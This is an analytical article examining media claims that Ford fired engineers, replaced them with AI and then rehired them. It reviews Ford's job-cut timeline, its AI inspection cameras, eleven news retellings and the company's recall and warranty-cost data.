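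In its next cut, in May 2025, Ford eliminated nearly 350 jobs in the United States and Canada, about 5% of the team that writes software for internet-connected vehicles. In the statement printed in Highways News' *Ford cuts 350 vehicle software jobs ‘to boost efficiency’*, a Ford spokesman said the company wanted "the right talent and organization" and did not mention AI. By then Ford had been adding specialists for about two years, and it describes them as veterans of vehicle design. Readers might still conclude that Ford rehired the people it had cut, because headlines use the number 350 for both groups.

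According to news coverage at the time, Ford did not name AI as a reason in any of these announcements. For the earlier rounds, this is fairly weak evidence that AI played no part, since employers rarely cited AI for job cuts before 2023. The reasons Ford did give are more informative because they match the jobs it cut. It cut managers when it planned to remove layers of management, and engineers who worked on combustion engines when it planned to build fewer of those engines. If AI had been an undisclosed reason, the cuts would probably have fallen on work that software could do, but no reporter described such a pattern.

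Ford's US salaried staff fell by about 5,300 from its 2020 peak, or roughly 15%, to about 30,700 in 2025, according to CNBC's *Detroit automakers have cut over 20,000 U.S. salaried jobs as AI looms* (2026). Much of that drop came by 2022, before most companies had any generative AI to give an engineer's work to. The three Detroit carmakers had about 102,000 US salaried employees that year, including 58,000 at General Motors. If Stellantis, the third company, had between 11,000 (its 2025 figure) and 15,000 (its 2020 figure), then Ford had between 29,000 and 33,000 and had already lost at least 3,000 of the 5,300.

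CNBC listed AI as the most recent of several technological changes behind the industry's job losses. It cited people familiar with General Motors' layoffs that month, who said changing needs involving AI were part of the reason. It cited no comparable source for Ford, which declined to comment. CBT News, a trade outlet for car dealers, used the same figures and attributed Ford's cuts to "EV-driven restructuring", but then wrote that AI was driving the "next wave" and quoted Farley in support.

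### How the inspection cameras work

MAIVS, the smartphone system, runs on image-recognition software from IBM. WardsAuto (2026) described how it works after a Ford manager and an IBM engineer presented it at a Michigan conference that June.

1. Ford's engineers collect pictures of good and bad assemblies and use them to train a model, which they load onto the phones.
2. As a vehicle reaches a station, the system reads its identification number to find out how Ford meant to build it.
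3. A phone photographs the connector, panel or wire in question, and the model on the phone returns a pass or a fail.
4. After a fail, the system logs the fault. An operator fixes it at the station if possible, and a process coach then clears the vehicle. Ford can also stop the line.

The speed matters because a fault gets harder to reach as the vehicle moves down the line. Pushing in a loose connector takes a second at the right station, but reaching it at the end of the line can take several hours.

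Ford (2026), *Inside Ford China's "AI Vision" Revolution*, describes the same system at the company's plant in Hangzhou. The phones there check parts of the chassis within two seconds and can stop the line immediately. Engineers need only 15 to 30 sample images to train a new model, so they can add checks quickly.

AiTriz uses live video instead of still pictures. MVPro Media's *From Recall Crisis to Vision-Driven Precision* describes high-resolution cameras that continuously film assembly points while a neural network checks the video for errors. The system can detect deviations of a millimeter. It also works better when something, such as a worker walking past, briefly blocks the camera's view, according to MENA TECH's *Ford Uses Two Different AI Systems for Quality Control in Its Factories* (2025). The system is named after Beatriz García Colado, the Ford developer in Spain who created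 it.

Both systems judge whether someone has assembled a vehicle as specified, whereas the technical specialists question the specification itself.

### Whether the cameras replaced inspectors

In all of these descriptions, the camera raises an alert and a person deals with it. It is unclear from them whether Ford needed fewer people to look for faults.

The best evidence that Ford did not dismiss engineers to replace them with AI comes from its Kentucky Truck Plant. WardsAuto reported that for the launch of the 2026 Expedition, a large SUV, Ford added 203 inspectors, 1,200 inspections and six times as many AI inspection tools as for the previous year's launch. A company using AI tools to replace inspectors would not normally add both at once. But this was one launch at one plant, and Ford has not published how many inspectors it employs overall.

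Ford's employees have also said repeatedly that the tools are there to help workers. Walter LaPlante, the engineer who led the creation of MAIVS, said so in Popular Science's *The father-son duo changing the world of automotive engineering at Ford*, and Corey Williams, the manager of Dearborn Truck Plant, said so in a Fox video. Nearly every company that installs automation says this, so it is weaker evidence than the hiring in Kentucky.

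IBM was blunter in a post about the software. Sankaran (2022) promoted it as a way to reduce "dependency on specialized labor" and cited Ford as a successful customer. He also wrote that human inspectors can overrule the software, which then learns from their corrections. His claim about labor was a sales pitch to manufacturers in general, and he did not write that Ford had removed anyone.

Some of Ford's other vision tools have taken over tasks from people. In the paint shop in Chongqing, China, workers used to read paper tags to see which vehicles needed a black roof. Software now reads the instructions and sends each vehicle to the right booth. Ford does not say what happened to the workers, who may have kept their jobs with one fewer task.

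MAIVS has probably taken over some checks in the same way. By June 2026 it had performed 150 million inspections and flagged 400,000 problems. Ford says only that a human worker may have missed these problems, so a worker might also have caught some of them. But none of the coverage describes Ford dismissing an inspector because a camera had taken over the job.

The job cuts also mostly affected people other than line inspectors. Inspectors in US car plants are usually hourly union workers, and Krisher reported that the 2022 cuts did not affect Ford's 56,000 union factory workers. The engineers who lost their jobs that year were salaried.

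### When the tools arrived

MAIVS is older than some coverage suggests. MENA TECH says it launched in January 2024, but that seems to be when it reached one plant. *How Ford is using AI, augmented-reality and 3D printing to improve quality* (2024), a Detroit News article reprinted in Oregon's Bend Bulletin, reports that MAIVS was installed at Van Dyke Electric Powertrain Center that month and that it made more than 60 million inspections across Ford in 2023.

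The system probably dates from about 2020. Ford began working with IBM that year, and Popular Science reports that LaPlante won a company award for MAIVS 17 years after his father won one in 2003, which would be 2020. In December 2021, Ford gave IBM an innovation award for the software behind the system, which was already in several plants. The system had its present name by 2022, when LaPlante presented it at a trade show (LaPlante, 2022, *Mobile Artificial Intelligence Vision System*). AiTriz came later, in December 2024.

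Ford's executives discussed the cameras with investors in October 2025, on the third-quarter earnings call that Bradley later treated as the start of a transition to AI. In Ford's *Earnings Call Transcript* (2025), Galhotra says that the company is deploying AI "across the entire industrial system". For example, he says that computer-aided design files now load in less than a minute and that Ford has added 900 AI-powered cameras to detect quality problems and help it manage supply disruptions.

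He presented this as modernization already under way and did not connect it with job cuts. In his opening remarks on the same call, Farley announced up to 1,000 new jobs to increase production of F-Series trucks. Those are factory jobs, so they are not evidence about engineers, but the call gives little support to the idea that Ford was replacing people with AI.

The dates line up as follows.

| Period | Job cuts | AI inspection tools | Technical specialists |
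|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2020 | 7,000 salaried jobs worldwide; retirement offers aimed at 1,400 in the US | Work with IBM begins in 2020 | Hiring not yet under way |
| 2021–2022 | 2,000 salaried and 1,000 contract jobs | MAIVS in several plants | Hiring not yet under way |
| 2023 | 3,800 planned in Europe; several hundred more in June, mostly in engineering | MAIVS performs more than 60 million inspections | Hiring begins around the middle of the year |
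| 2024–2025 | Nearly 350 software jobs in May 2025 | AiTriz arrives in December 2024; 900 cameras by October 2025 | Hiring continues |
| First half of 2026 | No new round in the coverage cited here | More than 1,000 cameras | About 350 added in total by June |

### Whether the order of events fits

AiTriz started running too late to fit the layoff version of the story. When it started in December 2024, Ford was about halfway through the three years in which it hired the specialists. At an even pace, Ford would have hired about 175 of the 350 by then, and about 270 by the October 2025 call. Whatever the actual pace, Ford cannot have hired the specialists who joined in 2023 and most of 2024 in response to AiTriz, because it was not yet running.

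The same argument does not work for MAIVS, because Ford was already using the system in several plants by 2022 rather than introducing it in January 2024. The cameras therefore came before the 2022 and 2023 job cuts and the hiring came after, which is the sequence the layoff version depends on.

Ford kept buying the cameras, which doesn't fit this account. In September 2024 it had MAIVS at more than 300 stations, and by October 2025 it had added 900 AI cameras. Those figures may not count quite the same thing, but the increase is too large for that to explain it. A company that had replaced people with cameras, watched quality fall and rushed to get the people back would be unlikely to install hundreds more cameras during the rehiring. The hiring was also spread over three years, which does not suggest a rush.

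None of this applies to the design software in Poon's admission, which no one has named or dated. Ford could have introduced an automated design checker in 2021, relied on it when choosing which engineers to dismiss in 2022, and discovered by mid-2023 that the designs were getting worse. That sequence would fit every date in the table, so the dates of the cameras don't rule it out, but there is no published evidence that it happened.

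The October 2025 call contains little evidence on this question. Galhotra's one example of AI in engineering was faster loading of design files, which saves engineers some waiting but does not determine whether a hose is in the right place.

### The best case for the layoff version

The claim that Ford dismissed engineers to replace them with AI is easier to defend without citing the cameras. Ford gave its older salaried staff a reason to retire in 2020 and dismissed engineers in 2022 and 2023. Experienced engineers left, Ford's executives admit that it relied too much on automation, and some of the people it later hired were former employees. Companies seldom announce that software will do the work of the people they are dismissing, so Ford's references to costs and electric vehicles do not rule out that it meant to replace engineers with software.

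Farley forecast that AI would replace half of US white-collar workers in an interview with the author Walter Isaacson at the Aspen Ideas Festival. CNBC and CBT News date the remark to July 2025, but *Fortune* (2025) had already reported on the interview on 27 June.

Farley's forecast is weaker evidence than it looks, because he made it while arguing for vocational training and presenting office work as the riskier alternative. According to Ma (2025), *Ford CEO Jim Farley warns AI will wipe out half of white-collar jobs*, he argued that the United States neglects the skilled trades and steers too many young people toward four-year degrees. Just before the line about AI, he asked whether technology companies, which were hiring far fewer entry-level workers, were really where "all of our kids" should go.

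Ma also reports that Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, had written to employees that month that he expected AI to reduce Amazon's corporate workforce over the next few years. Ma quotes nothing comparable from Farley about Ford. Farley also spoke about two years after the June 2023 cuts, which makes his remarks weaker evidence of the reasons for them. He may have held the same view in 2022 or 2023, but in the reports of those cuts he talks about skills, costs and electric vehicles.

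The defender's case still makes it quite plausible that AI could have influenced who stayed at Ford without anyone deciding to replace a particular engineer with it. Managers who expect software to handle more of the quality work may worry less when a veteran takes a buyout, and may put less effort into keeping the next one. Poon's remark that Ford had given too little attention to its most knowledgeable engineers fits this explanation well.

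The record also suggests that Ford may have taken engineers back because it had misjudged demand for electric cars. Ford dismissed combustion-engine engineers in 2022 because it expected to need fewer of them. By October 2025, Farley was telling investors that electric vehicles would be only about 5% of the US market in the near term, and that Ford was prioritizing hybrids, which still need combustion engines. If some of the returning specialists came from those engine teams, the misjudgment would explain both their dismissal and their return. This is a guess, since no one has reported which teams the returning engineers came from. But it needs no more assumptions than the AI story, and it builds on the reason Ford gave for the cuts.

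Proving the layoff version would require evidence that Ford dismissed particular people because AI would do their work, and that the same people were among the 350. An internal memo naming the team and the tool would be enough to prove the first point, as would consistent accounts from several engineers whose managers had told them that software was taking over their reviews. No outlet has published such evidence.

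## How the retellings changed the story, outlet by outlet

Some outlets reported the dismissals as fact without such evidence, the first of them on the day the news broke. Others came close to the same claim by changing a verb or two. A single web page often contains more than one version of the story.

### The first two days

*Ford Rehires Veteran Engineers After AI Quality Control Failures Lead to Recalls* (2026), an OECD monitor entry on the early coverage, lists eleven articles from 25 and 26 June. Nine of the headlines use verbs such as "rehire", "hire back" and "brought back", which imply that people were returning to Ford. Only Gadget Review wrote in its headline that Ford had fired them.

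That headline is listed under 25 June, the same date as The Verge's and Bloomberg's reports. The layoff version therefore came from those first reports, or from a quick retelling of them, on the day they were published, rather than developing slowly as outlets copied one another's mistakes.

According to the monitor's automated note, the Gadget Review article also covered Ford's recalls and fatal crashes involving its BlueCruise driver-assist system. Poon mentioned neither dismissals nor BlueCruise in his published remarks, so Gadget Review had already made his admission part of a much larger case against AI at Ford.

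Neowin's headline of 26 June, "Ford execs say they made a mistake when they replaced human engineers with AI", changed what Poon had admitted, though it did not use the word "fired". Poon had said that Ford "mistakenly" thought introducing AI and giving it the design requirements would be enough. He was describing a wrong belief about what software could do. According to the headline, the executives admitted that replacing engineers with AI was a mistake, which they did not do in any published quotation.

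The Next Web made a similar change that day. Under its headline, it reported Poon as saying that Ford "mistakenly believed AI could replace experienced workers", and its first paragraph said Ford had thought it could "swap in AI". Both paraphrase a sentence in which Poon spoke only of "introducing" AI.

The Next Web also suggested why the workers had gone, which Poon had left unclear. It called him vague on this point but added that "the broader picture is not", citing the roughly 5,300 salaried jobs Ford has shed since 2020 and Farley's forecast about white-collar workers. Ford did shed those jobs, but probably more than half of them by 2022, and Farley made the forecast in 2025. Neither fact shows why the engineers left. The Next Web never wrote that AI took the jobs, but readers who see these facts right after the remark about Poon will probably conclude that it did.

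### Eleven retellings side by side

The table below compares eleven retellings. ThePrint, an Indian news site, published *Ford Motors gets a reality check* (2026), and the Daily Wire, a conservative American site, published Wilson's *Iconic American Company Re-Hires Humans After AI Wasn’t Up To Their Jobs*. The rows for Gadget Review and Neowin cover only their headlines.

| Retelling | Headline | Stated source | Were people fired? | Was AI the reason? | Was the return quick? | How many came back? |
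|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gadget Review, 25 June | "Ford Fired Its Best Engineers, Let AI Take Over, Then Brought Them Back" | – | Yes | Implied | – | – |
| Neowin, 26 June | "Ford execs say they made a mistake when they replaced human engineers with AI" | – | "Replaced" | Yes | – | – |
| The Next Web, 26 June | "Ford had to rehire 350 engineers after its AI got vehicle quality wrong" | The Verge | No; they "left" | Implied | No mention | 350 in the headline; some of them new or promoted in the text |
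| Al Bawaba, 30 June | "Ford re-hires fired engineers after AI fails to meet expectations" | Bloomberg | Yes | Yes | Implied ("has now rehired") | Over 300 |
| ThePrint, 30 June | "Ford Motors gets a reality check. It rehires 300 engineers after AI flops" | Polymarket, Bloomberg, Ford | No | No | "Recently" | More than 300 |
| FOX 2 Detroit, 1 July | "Ford AI challenges: Engineers hired after reported layoffs" | The Verge, Bloomberg, Ford, FOX Business | In the headline and page title, not in the text | In the page title | No mention | Roughly 300 "hired" |
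| Rosenholtz, Motor1, updated 2 July | "Ford Brings Back Veteran Engineers After AI Falls Short" | Bloomberg, Ford | "May have" been | "May have" been | No mention | 350 |
| Black Enterprise, 6 July | "AI Fails To Rise To The Occasion As Ford Rehires 300 Veteran Engineers" | BBC | No; many had "left" | In the page title | No mention | More than 300 |
| Bradley, BGR, 6 July | "Ford Replaced Engineers With AI But Had To Hire Them Back Pretty Quickly" | Bloomberg | In the search description | Yes | Yes, in the headline | 350 hired, "many" of them former staff |
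| Tom's Guide, no date shown | "Ford replaced hundreds of engineers with AI — now it's bringing them back" | Bloomberg | Implied | Yes | Implied ("now") | More than 300 |
| Wilson, Daily Wire, no date shown | "Iconic American Company Re-Hires Humans After AI Wasn't Up To Their Jobs" | None | No | Implied | No; three years | More than 300, including people from suppliers |

The claim that engineers were dismissed very probably entered the story in the retelling. None of the retellings that mention dismissals gives a date for them or quotes anyone who lost a job. They mainly credit The Verge, Bloomberg and the BBC, but other outlets that relay what those three reported about the departures all say the engineers "left".

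Six of the eleven retellings credit Bloomberg but likewise omit the three-year period, which Kavermann took from the same Bloomberg report. Their writers either read the report and left the period out, or worked from someone else's summary.

At least one of the retellings seems likely to have relied on a summary. Bradley credits only Bloomberg for the remarks on the call, but the BGR article includes one of Poon's sentences with the British spelling "recognised". Black Enterprise and AfroTech, also American outlets, have the same sentence with that spelling and credit the BBC. Bradley had probably also read the BBC's report or an article that copied from it. Other retellings that name only one source may well have used more.

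### BGR and "pretty quickly"

No other headline in the table makes an explicit claim about speed. In the body, Bradley never states how long the hiring took. The word "quickly" seems to come from the order of events in the article. Bradley starts with the October 2025 earnings call, at which Ford supposedly "announced a broad transition to AI", then moves to the quality problems and ends with the hiring. If the transition began in October 2025 and Ford had its people back by June 2026, the reversal took at most eight months.

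The starting date is wrong, and Bradley had reason to doubt it. The article quotes Galhotra's remarks on the call and notes that Ford had "already begun" deploying AI by then. Bradley also links to a Bloomberg story whose headline, visible in the web address, reads "Ford Has Been Rehiring", which suggests that the rehiring had been under way for a while.

The body is more precise than the headline about who was hired. Bradley wrote that Ford ended up "hiring 350 experienced quality inspectors, many of whom had previously been with the company", which leaves room for new hires. But the search description says Ford "opted to re-hire those engineers", meaning the ones it had fired. BGR's page code also supplies this description to Facebook and X for link previews, so the firing, which the body never reports, appears in the text people are most likely to see without the article.

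In the page's code, BGR labeled the piece a short article with "evergreen" intent, meaning the site expected it to draw readers for a long time. The code also lists the source of the idea as Newzdash, a service that shows publishers which news topics people are searching for. The main image's name contains the headline, followed by a number that corresponds to 1 July if read as a computer time stamp. If that reading is right, the headline already included "pretty quickly" five days before publication, perhaps before Bradley had finished the text.

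### Black Enterprise and AfroTech

Black Enterprise and AfroTech both rely on the BBC, and both use their strongest wording outside the article text. Black Enterprise's page title includes "Replaced By AI", which does not appear in its headline. AfroTech's web address ends in "engineers who were replaced by ai", but its article begins more mildly, saying that Ford rehired "some of its workforce after relying on AI to take on the workload". Both articles then report that the engineers had left before anyone used their knowledge to train the tools.

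Black Enterprise nonetheless makes a stronger claim in the body of its article. After writing that many veterans had left, it adds that "Those veteran employees have since returned". The word "those" makes the people who left and the people Ford later took on the same group, which no first report claimed. In its last paragraph, Black Enterprise quotes Ford's press release, which uses the word "hiring". The article thus has Ford both rehiring more than 300 people and hiring approximately 300, without noting that these might be different things.

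### FOX 2 Detroit and the unnamed reports

FOX 2 Detroit refers to "reported layoffs", but nothing it quotes from the sources listed at the end of its article (The Verge, Bloomberg, Ford and FOX Business) mentions a layoff. The station uses "AI layoffs" in the page title. In the caption to the accompanying video, in which an executive from a building-technology company discusses AI, it writes that "we're learning" of several hundred hires after "AI-related layoffs".

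FOX 2 Detroit's article mentions "reported layoffs", which may refer to the real cuts among Ford's engineers that a Detroit newsroom would remember. But the article does not cite those cuts, and a reader in another city would have no way of knowing about the connection. The article is otherwise among the more restrained in the table. It says "hired" throughout, never "rehired", and at one point understates the number by saying Ford hired "several human engineers".

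### Al Bawaba and Tom's Guide

Al Bawaba is the only outlet in the table that gives the layoff version in every part of its page. According to its first sentence, Ford wanted to cut costs, fell for "the AI buzz" and fired its "top safety and quality engineers after deciding that AI can do their job". The article gives no evidence for the motive, the decision or the firings. Its quotations are Poon's familiar remarks about training data and design requirements.

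The search description repeats that first sentence but cuts off after "fire their top safety and quality engineer". Anyone who saw only the preview would read about the firing but not the article's main point, that AI couldn't do the work.

Al Bawaba also embedded a post from Polymarket, a betting market on world events that posts news on X. The post, dated 29 June, begins "JUST IN" and says Ford "rehires more than 300 veteran human engineers". By then the news was four days old and the hiring about three years old. The post did not mention a firing, but it started the story circulating again. ThePrint, which published on the same day as Al Bawaba, credited Polymarket with the news of the rehiring, then quoted Ford's press release further down.

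Ford wrote that its engineers "now act" as internal auditors, but ThePrint miscopied this as "not act". The error reverses the meaning, but it probably misled few people because the article's next sentence describes the auditing.

Tom's Guide never states in its text that Ford laid anyone off. It opens with job cuts at Amazon, Meta, Oracle and Salesforce, then presents Ford as a rare case of a company that reverses course and either returns to "the human workforce it released" or tries to hire new people. The second option would fit Ford fairly well, but several paragraphs later the article describes Ford as one of the companies that decided "to rehire its formerly laid-off employees". This wording treats the layoff as something readers already know, so it is harder to notice than it would be in a headline.

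### How the cameras got into the story

Much of this confusion goes back to Galhotra's October 2025 remarks about deploying AI "across the entire industrial system" and adding 900 cameras, which most of the retellings in the table use. Galhotra gave a specific number on the record, while Poon never named the design tools that had disappointed him, so a writer who wants to show readers what the failed AI looked like can find only the cameras.

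Al Bawaba said outright that the system "which Ford wanted to replace humans with" was 900 AI-powered cameras. In the Daily Wire, Wilson listed the cameras and some AI-assisted engineering tools, then wrote that "Poon said those systems fell short". Poon did not say that about the cameras in any published remark, and Ford praised them to *Fortune* the same week. Tom's Guide was more tentative, writing that "it seems like those efforts fell short of expectations".

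Using the October call this way also gets the order of events wrong. In Wilson's article, Ford hires engineers over three years to make up for cameras that it didn't describe to investors until the third year.

### Retellings that kept the facts

Other outlets worked from the same first reports but lost much less detail. GoAuto wrote that Ford had "brought back, hired or promoted around 350 veteran engineers over the past three years". That sentence gives all three routes into the job and the period, which is more than Ford included in either of its written statements. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East was nearly as exact, with "around 350 hires, new or rehires, in the past three years", but it left out the promotions.

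HRreview, Kavermann and Wilson all kept the three-year period and mentioned people from suppliers, but they used verbs that fit only former Ford employees. Kavermann wrote that Ford had "brought back" a group that included supplier specialists, and Wilson wrote that Ford "rehired" inspectors, "including former Ford employees and engineers from other automotive suppliers". The writers may have taken these verbs from headlines they had read.

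Carscoops' *Ford Asked AI To Build Better Cars, Then Rehired Humans* shows that detail tends to disappear at the top of the page. In the headline, Ford "rehired humans", and in the line below, it had to "rehire over 350 engineers". The bullet points and body use the fuller wording, that Ford had to "hire, promote, and bring back" engineers. "Rehired" is shorter and makes a better story, but it leaves out the new hires and promotions.

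Even the outlets that got the facts right usually used "rehire" in their headlines, so the accurate text below didn't help anyone who read only the headline.

### Revisions and corrections

Only two articles discussed here have a note about changes, and Motor1's is the more informative. On 2 July, Motor1 added Ford's statement to the top of Rosenholtz's article and told readers it had updated "the story and headline" to reflect the new details. Ford said in the statement that it had added the specialists "through internal promotions or new talent".

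Motor1 added Ford's account to the page without reconciling the old text with it. The summary above the statement still reads "Ford rehired 350 engineers because AI couldn't reach the desired quality checks", and the line under the headline states that Ford rehired over 300. Further down, Rosenholtz writes that Ford "may have rehired employees who were let go in favor of using AI" and also taken on "additional workers". The "may have" expresses doubt, and "additional workers" allows for newcomers. A few lines later, however, Rosenholtz writes without qualification that all 350 "were brought back" and that Ford did it "temporarily to train their own replacements".

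The note on Rogelberg's *Fortune* article mentions only "additional context from a Ford representative", without identifying the added passages. Nothing in the article suggests that *Fortune* withdrew a claim, and it had little to withdraw, since Rogelberg had written "hired" and given the three years.

None of the articles that reported or implied dismissals, including those from Al Bawaba, FOX 2 Detroit and Tom's Guide, has a correction notice. BGR's page code gives the same minute for publication and last modification, so the site recorded no later edit to the description containing the word "fired". BGR and Black Enterprise published their articles four days after Motor1 printed Ford's statement, but neither used it.

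In its statement to Motor1, Ford explained how it added the specialists but did not deny having fired anyone, and no outlet reports that Ford asked for a retraction. An editor who questioned the word "fired" would have found no replacement wording from Ford and would have had to go back to the first reports to see that they didn't use it.

### From "left" to "fired" in five changes

In the careful version of the story, many of Ford's veterans had left, and the company then hired, promoted or brought back about 350 engineers over three years, partly to improve AI tools it had trusted too much. Five changes of wording turn this into a story about Ford reversing AI layoffs, though few articles make all five.

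Poon spoke of introducing AI. In *Ford Rehires Veteran Engineers After AI Quality Checks Fall Short*, the Cypriot news outlet Politis described AI systems as "introduced to replace human inspection", a purpose Poon did not mention.

**"Left" becomes "fired".** This is the most serious change, because it invents an act by Ford. Retellings often use softer words than "fired". The Mary Sue's *Ford is quietly rehiring hundreds of veteran engineers*, a retelling of an article in *People*, has the subheading "It brought back the people it had let go". The sentence under it reports only that Ford hired 350 engineers over three years, "many of them former employees". *Man Bites Machine*, an opinion post on the newsletter site Substack, states outright that "Ford fired the humans, hired the AI, broke everything".

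**"Hired" becomes "rehired".** This is by far the most common change and the easiest to excuse, since Galhotra had said "brought back". Outlook Business' *Ford Calls Back Its 'Gray Beards' After Betting Too Much on AI* correctly reports that many engineers "left", but then says Ford rehired "more than 350", a figure Ford used for a group that included promoted staff. Politis' *Ford Brings Back Veteran Human Engineers After AI Quality Systems Underdeliver* describes the specialists from suppliers as "workers who had moved on to suppliers", where Rogelberg had written only "workers from suppliers". "Moved on" implies that they used to work at Ford, which allows all 350 to be counted as rehires.

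Only Bradley's headline outright changes three years to "quickly". Most retellings leave out the three-year period, so readers will assume that what they see in this week's news happened recently.

**Engineers become inspectors.** Bloomberg's headline used the word "inspectors" on the first day, so the retellings did not introduce it, but it fits badly. Wilson's article calls the engineers "quality inspectors" in its second paragraph, then later describes them running weekly design reviews and looking for failure points in blueprints.

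## Whether AI caused Ford's quality problems and the veterans cured them

Many articles also say that AI caused faults in Ford's vehicles, that the faults cost Ford billions of dollars, and that the returning engineers fixed them. The title of the OECD monitor's entry on the early coverage includes the first claim, "AI Quality Control Failures Lead to Recalls". The recalls and the billions in costs are real, but the evidence linking either to AI is weak.

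### Recalls in 2025 and 2026

In a recall, a carmaker offers free repairs for a safety defect or a breach of a federal standard. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, tracks recalls. *Ford's Many Recalls Are Leading To Months-Long Waits For Dealer Repairs* (Kalmowitz, 2026) used NHTSA data to report 153 Ford recalls covering 12,958,128 vehicles in 2025. In 2026, there were 75 recalls covering 14,037,387 vehicles by 24 September. By 2 December, at least four more had brought the total to at least 79 recalls and about 14.8 million vehicles. A vehicle with two recalls counts twice in these totals.

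So 2026 looks better than 2025 by number of recalls but worse by number of vehicles, because a few recalls early in the year were very large. Ford had issued only 34 recalls by 5 May, according to Motor1's *Ford Has Already Recalled 9.8 Million Cars This Year* (2026), but they covered an average of nearly 290,000 vehicles each, compared with about 85,000 in 2025.

Reported totals for Ford's 2025 recalls range from 89 to 153, mainly because reports counted on different dates. The Auto Wire's *Ford Sets New Recall Record in 2025* (2025) gives 89 by July, already more than General Motors' previous full-year record of 77. Rogelberg's figure of 90 is also from July, and the 94 in some articles probably dates from shortly afterward. Motor1 (2025) counted 138 by the end of November, and *Ford shatters decade-old recall record with 152 safety alerts issued this year* (Wehner and Genovese, 2025) gives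 152 by 26 December. Delays in NHTSA's data can explain the small differences among the later figures of 150, 152 and 153.

Rogelberg used the July count of 90 in an article published the following June, so a reader could mistake it for the full-year total. The article also says that Ford has made a concerted effort to improve quality "since then". But Ford had reorganized in 2023, and in July 2025 the Detroit Free Press had already published LaReau's *Ford has spent 18 months trying to fix quality problem* (2025).

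The number of recalls also depends on how hard a company and its regulator look for defects. In late 2024 NHTSA fined Ford for not complying with recall requirements and put it under a three-year consent order, a settlement that includes quarterly meetings with the regulator. Michael Brooks, who runs the consumer group Center for Auto Safety, told LaReau that to anyone unaware of NHTSA's pressure, Ford would seem to have "a quality disaster on its hands."

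Industry figures support Brooks's point. According to NHTSA's *2025 Annual Report Safety Recalls* (2026), vehicle recalls that the regulator influenced rose from 40 in 2024 to 102 in 2025, while all others fell from 910 to 789. NHTSA does not say how many of the 102 were Ford's. Regulatory pressure doesn't account for the defects, but it makes a record year for recalls a poor measure of how well Ford was building vehicles that year.

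### Model years and faults

Many of the 2025 recalls covered 2021 to 2024 models, The Auto Wire reported, and electrical systems had the most recalls, according to Motor1. Accardi's *Ford Sets A Record For Most Recalls Ever Issued* links about 40 of the recalls to software fixes that were incomplete or that Ford couldn't verify. Ford managers said roughly 80% of the vehicles in the 2026 wave had software problems that an update or a short visit could fix (Hoodline, *Dearborn Giant Ford Swamps Rival Carmakers in Recalls*, 2026, citing The Detroit News). A software fault in a car need not involve AI, though a reader of headlines about failed AI could easily assume it does.

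Some of the recalled vehicles are older than any of the AI tools discussed here. In June 2026, days before the press call, Ford issued a second recall of more than 387,000 vehicles made between 2012 and 2020 because its earlier repairs had failed (Hughes, 2026, *Ford Can't Even Get Recalls Right, Has To Re-Recall Over 387,000 Vehicles*). Ford began working with IBM on its inspection cameras only in 2020.

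The most serious recent recall involves a part that wears out. On 2 December 2026, NHTSA's *Ford Recalls 700K Vehicles for Lethal Carbon Monoxide Risk While Idling* announced the recall of 704,152 Escapes (model years 2020–2022) and Bronco Sports (2021–2024). Heat and mechanical stress can crack the inlet of the catalytic converter, which lets carbon monoxide into the cabin while the engine idles. Ford knows of two deaths that may be related.

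A camera on the assembly line would not have caught this, because the crack develops gradually after the vehicle leaves the factory. A good design review might have caught it, but Ford was already building affected Escapes by November 2018, more than four years before it started adding the technical specialists. It kept building affected Bronco Sports until November 2024.

Some of the recalls involve newly built vehicles, however. In July 2026 Ford recalled 79,579 Explorers and Lincoln Aviators built between November 2025 and June 2026 because the driver's seat could recline by itself. Ford traced the fault to a motor from a new supplier, according to Carscoops' *Ford Hit 13.5 Million Recalls This Year With A Driver's Seat* (2026). In October it recalled 36,994 Lincoln Navigators from model years 2025 to 2027 because residue on a rear touchscreen could make the front passenger seat move (Daily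 Voice's *Crash, Injury Risks Prompt Several Ford Recalls Amid Growing Safety Concerns* (2026)). Ford built these vehicles after the specialists had begun their reviews. The two recalls don't show that the reviews are failing, but it is too strong to say that the specialists cured Ford's quality problems.

None of the coverage cited here traces a recall to MAIVS, AiTriz or any other AI inspection tool. This is only moderate evidence that the tools were not to blame, because recall notices usually describe the faulty part and how it fails, but rarely explain why nobody noticed the fault earlier.

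Again, the best case for blaming AI rests on the unnamed design software in Poon's admission. If Ford trusted such software around 2020, it could have approved bad designs that reached customers in the 2021–2024 models, which are prominent among the recalls. But Poon said only that AI had not produced the quality Ford expected, not that it had made the vehicles worse, and nobody has linked a particular fault to the software.

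### What the faults cost

Ford's filings combine ordinary warranty repairs with recalls and similar campaigns. The table from its annual filing, reproduced in edgar.tools' *Commitments and Contingencies*, includes these figures.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments for warranty repairs and recalls | $5.831 billion | $5.733 billion | −1.7% |
| Money set aside for vehicles newly under warranty | $6.294 billion | $6.707 billion | +6.6% |

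Rogelberg wrote that recalls were costing Ford $4.8 billion a year "by mid-2024". The table combines recalls with warranty repairs, so it can't be used to check a figure for recalls alone. If Rogelberg meant the combined total, the figure is about $1 billion too low for 2024.

The $4.8 billion is probably the combined total for 2023, the last full year for which figures would have been available in mid-2024. OpenCapital, a site that compiles company data, calculates that Ford's payments grew by an average of 9.7% a year from 2021 to 2025. Working back from $5.733 billion at that rate gives about $4.8 billion for 2023. This is an estimate, since payments may not have grown evenly. If it is right, the figure includes the cost of ordinary warranty repairs, such as replacing broken window motors, and *Fortune* was wrong to attribute all of it to recalls.

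Ford said in its June press release that warranty costs fell in 2025 and that it expected them to fall again in 2026. Warranty payments fell by $98 million in 2025. In the first quarter of 2026 they rose 2.1% from a year earlier, to $1.49 billion, according to OpenCapital. Farley's figure of "hundreds and hundreds of millions of dollars" is several times the 2025 drop, so he was probably using another measure or including future savings.

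Ford set aside more money for newly sold vehicles, which could mean that it expects them to need more repairs, that it sold more vehicles, or that repairs became more expensive. None of these figures shows how much of the cost, if any, was due to AI.

### The 2026 Initial Quality Study

Ford's strongest evidence of improvement is its result in the Initial Quality Study, which measures problems in the first 90 days of ownership. Ford owners reported 152 problems per 100 vehicles in 2026, against an industry average of 175, and the brand rose from tenth among mainstream brands in 2025 to first. Nissan came second with 156.

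Ford says it improved by 41 points in a year, which puts its 2025 score at 193, almost the same as that year's industry average of 192. The industry as a whole improved by 17 points, and Ford's veteran engineers presumably had little to do with that. That leaves about 24 points particular to Ford, which is still a large improvement for one year.

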